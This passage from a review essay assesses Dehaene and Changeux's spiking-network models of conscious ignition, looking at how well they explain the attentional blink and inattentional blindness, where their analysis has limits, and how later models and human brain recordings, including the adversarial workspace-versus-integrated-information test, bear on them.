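Here g is the share of guesses, which are equally likely to land anywhere on the wheel, and σ is the imprecision of the other answers. If the blink blurs T2, σ should rise, but if it removes T2 on some trials, g should rise. Asplund and colleagues found that the lag changed the chance of seeing T2 but not the precision of the answers.

*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* gives a reason to doubt that this evidence is decisive. This 2020 reanalysis starts from a model in which noisy neurons store the colour and the signal can have any strength. As the signal weakens, the fitted width σ grows only up to a limit, and further errors then look like guesses. In the blink data, σ was already near this limit at the longest lag, where T1 should hardly interfere. A gradual weakening of T2 would therefore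 have shown up mainly in the guess rate g, as would an all-or-none loss.

Karabay and colleagues (2022), in *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink*, found both graded and discrete losses with the same kind of analysis. When T1 made people spread their attention over more than one location, the loss was graded, and reports of a blinked T2 were poorer but still tended toward the right answer. When attention stayed on a single location, the loss was discrete. The limit on σ affects the discrete result more than the graded one, because a real change in precision can show up only when σ has room to grow.

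The blink also seems to damage some features of T2 more than others. In *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018) found a larger drop in reports of T2's identity or category than in reports of its colour, although people did about equally well on both outside the blink. In the 2003 network, T2 enters C and D as a whole or not at all, so every feature should suffer equally. A larger network could admit T2's colour without its identity, but then a person could be conscious of part of a target.

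*Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports separate measures of how well people noticed a striped second target (T2) and how well they judged its tilt. At short lags, accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for noticing T2 and by 13.5 for judging its tilt. People also more often noticed T2 but got its tilt wrong. That could reflect partial perception, but false alarms also rose, so some of these answers were probably guesses. The blink reduced people's ability to tell whether T2 was there, without making them more reluctant to report it.

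Graded behaviour is compatible with an all-or-none mechanism. Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, built small networks in which an area combining sight and sound could send feedback to a visual area, an auditory area, both or neither. Feedback to only one of the senses produced intermediate reaction times, even though the networks used the sharp responses that theories of ignition require. Reaction times in 29 people were also intermediate when they noticed only the flash or only the sound of a combined pair. The networks' result depends on having two senses that can succeed or fail separately, so it does not show how a single feature could be half seen.

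Dehaene still defends all-or-none access, but he places a gradual stage before it. In an experiment with Sébastien Marti, people watched twelve images at nine per second and had to report the one in a green frame. Brain recordings suggested that an early process strengthens several images by varying amounts, and that a later one selects a single image in an all-or-none way. Only the later process tracked what people reported. This account allows some graded effects, but it does not easily explain graded reports of T2, which should follow the later stage.

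The evidence suggests that the blink can be all-or-none and largely was in the experiment that accompanied the model. The later studies do not support extending this to every blink.

### Ignition without a stimulus

In the 2005 simulations, the network sometimes ignited with no input. For 200 to 300 milliseconds, the cells for one item fired together at all four levels, at rates approaching 50 to 100 spikes per second, while the rival columns in C and D stopped firing. The activity almost always began in D and spread down through C and B to A, where firing was weaker. An external stimulus ignites the levels in the opposite order.

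Arousal determined how often spontaneous ignition occurred. It was rare when the neuromodulatory current was between −0.6 and −1.0 μA/cm², the range used to study the response to stimuli. It became common beyond −1.0, and beyond −1.2 ignitions followed one another steadily. When the network contained more than two items, they ignited one at a time in random order. Dehaene and Changeux compared this to psychologist William James's "stream" of consciousness, though the network produced separate episodes rather than a continuous flow.

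To see how such an episode affects a stimulus, they found an isolated spontaneous ignition of item 1 at a current of −1.0. The simulation was deterministic, so they could replay the episode exactly and add a stimulus for item 2 at different moments. During the ignition, the stimulus caused only a short burst in A and B, which occasionally reached C and D before dying out. The same stimulus ignited normally before or after the spontaneous ignition. If it came just before the spontaneous ignition was due, it prevented that ignition.

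Whichever item ignites first therefore keeps the other out, whether it came from a stimulus or arose spontaneously. For this reason, more arousal does not always help a stimulus ignite the network. Up to a point it lowers the stimulus's threshold, but at higher levels spontaneous activity occupies the network more often. If spontaneous ignitions filled 60% of the time, for example, they would block roughly 60% of brief stimuli that arrived at random.

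### Can this explain inattentional blindness?

Dehaene and Changeux proposed that the same blocking could underlie inattentional blindness. They predicted that the distracting task or thought would strongly activate prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas before the unexpected object appeared, and that the object would then cause only a brief bottom-up response in specialised areas. They knew of just one brain-imaging study that directly supported the second prediction.

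An obvious difficulty is that the person in the gorilla suit is in view for about five seconds, while a spontaneous ignition lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds. Blocking the gorilla throughout would take about 17 to 25 ignitions in a row, with no gap long enough for the gorilla to trigger its own. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux mentioned in 2003 that strong spontaneous activity could block stimuli for longer than the blink does. But in the simulation published in 2005, a single isolated ignition blocks a stimulus, and the stimulus ignites normally once that episode is over. People in these experiments are also usually busy with an external task, such as counting passes, which could keep refreshing its own representation, whereas the simulated network has no such task.

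The experiments of Nartker and colleagues, with more than 25,000 participants, raise the separate question of whether anything blocks the object completely. Even the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing could, as a group, locate an extra line better than chance. Their sensitivity was equivalent to about 60% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. When a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds, the effect was much smaller, equivalent to about 52% correct for its colour and 55% for its form, and people could not reliably say which side it had been on.

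The model allows for some leftover information, since a blocked stimulus still activates the lower areas. But that activity lasts only a fraction of a second, and the network has no memory, so the model cannot explain how people answered questions about the moving shape after the trial ended and they had reported their count.

Nartker and colleagues favour a graded view of awareness, but their group results also fit an all-or-none view. In their first experiment, participants who denied noticing the line scored 63.6% when asked to locate it. The same score would result if 27% of them had seen the line clearly but were reluctant to say so, and the other 73% had seen nothing and guessed. This explanation is harder to believe for the highly confident group, because about a fifth of them would have had to see the line and then firmly deny it.

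Repeated trials with the same person could help separate the two interpretations, as they did for the attentional blink. Such trials are difficult in studies of inattentional blindness, because once people have been asked about an unexpected object, they start looking for one.

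## What kind of result the models are, and how they have held up

The 2003 and 2005 papers report computer experiments and contain no theorems about ignition. The runs prove that at least one network of this design can ignite, but not that all such networks would, and they give no formula for how long a stimulus has to last.

### Why there is no formula for the threshold

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, called ignition a bifurcation because firing in area D fell into two groups across trials. Dehaene and Changeux (2005) went further by measuring the critical duration at several levels of arousal and naming the type of both transitions. However, they identified the types from the simulation's behaviour, without analysing the equations.

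Deriving the threshold would mean finding the network's steady states, including the unstable one that separates silence from ignition, and following them as arousal or connection strength changes. That is hard for this network. In the oscillating version, every neuron has a voltage and a potassium variable, and the 480 excitatory cortical cells also have an adaptation variable, which makes 2,400 variables before counting the synapses. Because of transmission delays, the network's activity at each moment also depends on its earlier activity. Neither paper uses the usual workaround, which is to replace each column with its average activity and check the simpler system against the full one.

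Mapping the bifurcation would also have tested the label "first-order". Transitions of that kind normally show hysteresis, in which a system jumps up at one value of a parameter and falls back at a lower one. Dehaene and Changeux report no test for this, though they could have run one by switching off adaptation, which lets ignition last indefinitely, and then slowly raising and lowering arousal.

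They claimed that some of the behaviour is "generic", meaning independent of the simulation's details. Mathematics supports part of this claim for the onset of gamma oscillations, because the square-root growth in amplitude occurs near any supercritical Hopf bifurcation. However, the finding that the model column has such a bifurcation is still numerical.

They also called the roughly fixed duration of ignition after a brief stimulus generic, and their evidence for this comes entirely from numerical simulations. Ignition survived moderate changes to arousal and to the strength and density of the top-down connections, and it occurred with every source of spontaneous activity they tried. But they report no runs with more neurons, more levels or a different assignment of receptors. The behaviour can fairly be called robust to the changes they made, which is a weaker claim than calling it generic.

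### What the designers built in

Some of the best-known results follow closely from the models' wiring. The table separates the features the researchers chose from the behaviour they could find only by running the simulations.

| Result | Built in | Found by running the network |
|---|---|---|
| Only one item ignites at a time | Strong inhibition between rival columns | Whichever item ignites first wins, even if it had no stimulus |
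| Activity sustains itself | Top-down excitation, stronger for the same item | A critical duration, and two separate groups of trials near it |
| Ignition ends | Spike-rate adaptation | A similar duration for all brief stimuli |
| A missed T2 still activates A and B | No rivalry between items in A and B | T2's activity dies out without support from C and D |
| Gamma oscillations | Sodium and potassium currents in each cell | Similar oscillations in columns without those currents |

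In 1998, Vogel and colleagues found that a missed T2 still evokes several early electrical waves in the brain and the N400, a wave related to meaning, but not the P300, a large later wave. Dehaene and colleagues compared these results with their simulated firing rates, which held steady in A and B and dropped in C and D. The two patterns are similar, but the model's designers knew about the recordings and had put the competition only in C and D, so reproducing the split between spared and lost activity is a weak test.

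Sorting simulated trials by how much activity reached area D gave a less expected result. Trials that later ignited had a slightly larger first burst in the T2 column of area B. Dehaene and colleagues attributed this to the cells' state when the stimulus arrived, which affects both the first burst and the chance of ignition. The same could happen in a real brain, so an early difference between seen and unseen trials need not be part of becoming conscious.

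The choice of adaptation to end ignition is also open to question. Sergent's doctoral thesis, which reprints the 2003 paper, mentions studies of patients with brain damage that suggest a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet may also help to end the blink by redirecting attention to T2.

### From ignition to consciousness

The simulations show sustained firing in areas C and D. To connect this firing to consciousness, Dehaene and colleagues hypothesized that in a larger network it would spread information about the stimulus across the brain, and that this broadcast makes the stimulus reportable. The simulations test neither hypothesis, because nothing in the network receives a broadcast. Dehaene and Changeux left that step to "a more complete model".

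Connor and Shanahan (2010), in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections*, simulated the step missing from the 2003 model, which they noted covered only access to the workspace. Their network has a workspace of 1,600 spiking neurons and three "specialist" groups of 2,048 neurons each, which can communicate only through the workspace. Excitatory workspace neurons form about 256 closed loops of roughly five cells, each linking distant parts of the workspace. When one specialist activates a set of loops, the pattern circulates and reaches the other specialists. A new pattern increases general inhibition and drives out the old one.

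This shows that spiking neurons can broadcast a pattern as well as sustain it. But the result again depends largely on the wiring. Connor and Shanahan allowed each excitatory neuron to belong to only one loop and barred connections between loops, so that patterns would not blur into one another. Their patterns also fade slowly instead of switching on and off. They accepted this partly because strict on–off activity seems to be rare in real working memory.

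A philosophical objection applies even to a model with broadcasting. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner presented it in 2007 as the "small network argument". Many theories name some property of neural activity as the basis of consciousness, but a network of fewer than ten neurons can often be built to have that property. Either the theory is missing something, or its supporters have to accept that such a small network is conscious, which almost nobody believes.

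Ignition is easy to reproduce in a model. Two model units that excite themselves and inhibit each other can have a threshold, hold one item and keep another out. If these properties were enough for consciousness, both the two-unit model and the 960-neuron network would be conscious.

A workspace theorist can reply that ignition alone was never supposed to be enough. Mashour and colleagues define ignition as amplifying and sustaining a representation so that local processors across the brain can use it, and a network of two units has no such processors. The critic can then add a few more neurons and call them processors for memory and report. If the theorist answers that real processors have to be numerous or complex, the theorist needs to say how numerous or complex, and why. *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* describes a later version of the argument by Doerig and colleagues, who dismiss such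 additions as "curve-fitting" because the theories do not predict them.

Another option is to accept the conclusion. Giulio Tononi, who developed the rival integrated information theory, does this when critics use the argument against him. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, he replies that intuitions about which things are conscious are often wrong. This reply fits his theory, which allows consciousness in very simple systems, better than it fits a theory about sharing information among many specialised processors.

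The most defensible reply is to limit the theory to how human brains select information for report and deliberate use. A tiny network that imitates one step of that process is then not a counterexample, just as a small pump is not a counterexample to a theory of the heart. Limited this way, the theory gives no general test for which systems are conscious, but the simulations do not depend on having one. Dehaene and Changeux called their network "artificial and formal" and offered ignition as a minimal mechanism for conscious access, without claiming that the program was conscious.

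### A model of the macaque cortex

The most detailed successor is the 2025 model by Klatzmann and colleagues. They include Dehaene and Sergent, who are proponents of the theory, so the model is not an independent check. It covers 40 areas of the macaque cortex, each with two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population. Measurements from monkeys set the strength of the connections between areas and the differences in how much excitation each area receives.

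Klatzmann and colleagues injected a weak current into the primary visual cortex (V1) for 50 milliseconds. V1 activity rose roughly in proportion to the current and then fell back, whether or not the rest of the cortex responded. In area 9/46d of the prefrontal cortex, activity either climbed to a high level by about 200 milliseconds, which they counted as a detected stimulus, or hit, or returned to baseline, which they counted as a miss. Frontal and parietal areas fired at about 40 spikes per second on hits and at no more than about 5 on misses.

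To explain the difference, they analysed a much smaller circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Its state can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the activity of excitatory synapses on one axis and inhibitory synapses on the other. Two curves mark the points where excitation and inhibition, respectively, stop changing. The circuit can rest only where the curves cross. Without a stimulus, they cross at two stable states, with excitation near 0 and 0.5, and at an unstable state near 0.2.

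As in the toy example, the stimulus temporarily removes the low state, here by lifting the excitation curve until only the high crossing remains. For a given stimulus, random noise determines whether the circuit passes the unstable state in time, and so whether the trial is a hit or a miss. The 2003 and 2005 papers lack this kind of analysis, although it applies directly only to the small circuit. The argument for extending it to the 40-area model is that the areas in that model behave similarly.

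Klatzmann and colleagues also varied which cells and receptors the long-distance connections act on. They found three regimes, in which a strong, brief stimulus left no lasting activity, lasting activity across the entire cortex, or lasting activity only in association areas. The third best matches recordings from animals. This qualifies the claim that ignition is generic, because self-sustaining activity arises easily in a network with strong feedback, but keeping it within the right areas requires particular wiring.

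The researchers tuned the model so that area 9/46d would have two stable states. They did not choose the rest of the igniting network, which turned out to contain about 17 areas, mostly frontal and parietal. The anatomical data therefore helped determine which areas ignited.

The third regime changes the 2003 and 2005 design in several ways:

| Feature | 2003 and 2005 networks | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
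| Targets of top-down connections | Same rule for excitatory and inhibitory cells; mainly amplifying | Both cell types, often with a net inhibitory effect on lower areas |
| Receptors in top-down connections | NMDA only | Both types, with a larger NMDA share than in bottom-up connections |
| Excitation within an area | AMPA only | Mostly NMDA, with some AMPA |
| Early sensory areas during ignition | A second, prolonged peak | Return to baseline |

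AMPA receptors contribute a large current even in feedback pathways. When Klatzmann and colleagues isolated one top-down pathway and stimulated it for 10 milliseconds, the peak AMPA current was more than five times the peak NMDA current. Within areas, NMDA receptors had to supply most of the excitation. With an NMDA share of 0.2, the ignited areas fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second, compared with 40 at a share of 0.8. But with NMDA receptors alone, the two stable states disappeared.

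The last row of the table bears on one of the original models' main predictions, Dehaene and Changeux's expectation that activity in visual cortex would be amplified late when a stimulus becomes conscious. Some monkey experiments had found this amplification, but Klatzmann and colleagues note that many other studies found little or none. They suggest that early visual areas may stay active only when a task requires fine visual detail.

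The model also predicts that NMDA receptors make up a smaller share of glutamate receptors in higher areas than in sensory ones. The original networks might imply something similar, since their lower areas receive the most top-down input. Measurements from macaque cortex matched the prediction, with the NMDA share falling as an area's position in the hierarchy rose (r = −0.81). Higher areas have more of both NMDA and AMPA receptors per neuron, but the increase is larger for AMPA. With the measured receptor densities, the model still ignited in association areas.

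This is good support for the wiring scheme, but earlier studies of human tissue had already found a falling NMDA share, so the direction of the result was unsurprising. The measurements also give only totals for each area. They do not show whether the receptors sit at bottom-up, top-down or local synapses, which is the part of the scheme that matters most for ignition. The model also leaves out the thalamus, cortical layers and transmission delays, all of which the older networks had. It simulates the detection of a single faint stimulus and has not yet reproduced the attentional blink.

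### A blink without a workspace

A rival model shows that a network can produce an attentional blink without a hierarchy of areas or a global workspace. In *Is attentional blink a byproduct of neocortical attractors?*, David Silverstein and Anders Lansner (2011) simulated a single patch of cortex that stores patterns as memories. Each stored pattern is an attractor, a state the network moves toward when it receives part of the pattern. They presented 14 patterns, two targets and 12 distractors, at intervals of 100 milliseconds. To represent what the viewer was looking for, they made the targets' cells slightly more excitable and the distractors' cells less excitable.

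A pattern counted as recognised if its attractor became active. Once the first target's attractor was active, it inhibited the others, so a second target that came soon afterwards often went unrecognised. Silverstein and Lansner then strengthened and prolonged inhibition to imitate benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The simulated attentional blink became longer, as it does in people who take these drugs. Dehaene and colleagues had proposed similar drug tests in 2003 but had not simulated them.

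The two models share self-sustaining excitation and competition through inhibition, which may be all that an attentional blink requires. They differ over where the competition takes place and whether the winner has to be broadcast. The shape of the blink does not settle either question, so reproducing it gives little support to workspace theory in particular. Recordings that show which brain areas respond, and when, are more useful for deciding between the models.

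### Recordings from people

Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene ran the first direct test in 2005. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) during a simplified version of the blink experiment and compared trials on which people rated T2 as seen or unseen. The early waves were the same on both. The recordings diverged rapidly about 270 milliseconds after T2, and several later waves appeared only when people had seen it. This fits the predicted sequence of normal early processing followed by a late response that may or may not occur. The timing differs from the 2005 simulation, where ignited and failed trials separated at about 110 milliseconds.

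In 2007, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene varied the delay between a brief digit and its mask. People began to see the digit at delays of around 50 milliseconds. Activity in the first 250 milliseconds showed substantial processing even of unseen digits. Only activity after about 270 milliseconds, spread over frontal, parietal and temporal areas, followed the same steep curve as people's reports of seeing the digit.

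Both experiments asked people to report what they saw, so the late activity could reflect deciding or preparing an answer. The P300 is an especially doubtful sign of awareness because stimuli can evoke it without awareness, as Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026) note in *Illuminating consciousness*. They add that experiments without reports usually link awareness to areas at the back of the brain, although people in those experiments may still think about what they see.

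In 2021, Sergent and colleagues played faint sounds to people who sometimes had to report them and sometimes just listened. Even when people just listened, the same sound produced sustained late activity on some trials but not others, and the two kinds of trial diverged after about 250 to 300 milliseconds. According to Klatzmann and colleagues, frontal and parietal areas still showed this pattern without reports, while activity in areas that prepare movement disappeared. This is the closest match in human recordings to the two groups of trials in the simulations.

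The largest test produced a more mixed result. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration with supporters of both theories, who agreed on the predictions in advance. The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers used brain scans for 120 participants, magnetic recordings for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 patients with epilepsy.

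Workspace theory predicted a brief ignition in prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished, because the blank screen is a new conscious content. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes, as Ferrante and colleagues did, that low sensitivity is unlikely to explain its absence in prefrontal cortex.

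The results also challenged integrated information theory, because the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it predicted within the back of the cortex.

The missing second response counts against the theory in its current form, in which the workspace falls silent during a long stimulus and reignites afterwards. That idea came after the 2005 simulation, which did not predict a second response. In the simulation, a long stimulus kept the network active until the stimulus ended, and there was no column representing a blank screen that could ignite afterwards.

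Signals from prefrontal electrodes distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy for a few tenths of a second, but they carried no detectable information about which face or object a person was seeing. In the simulated network, by contrast, areas C and D encode the exact item. The finding raises the possibility that prefrontal cortex receives only a summary of what a person sees. It does not refute the network's design, because electrodes that pick up thousands of cells at once might miss a code spread over scattered neurons.

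Workspace theorists responded in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They point out that the experiment confirmed that the prefrontal cortex responds briefly when an image appears, however long the image lasts and even when it is irrelevant to the task. They also object that every image was easy to see, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's central concern. Both points are fair, but neither explains the missing response when the image vanished. Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, still presents ignition as a key prediction of the theory and conscious access as a phase transition.

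Recordings from single neurons could show whether the electrodes used in humans missed a finer code. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice, where such recordings are much easier to make.
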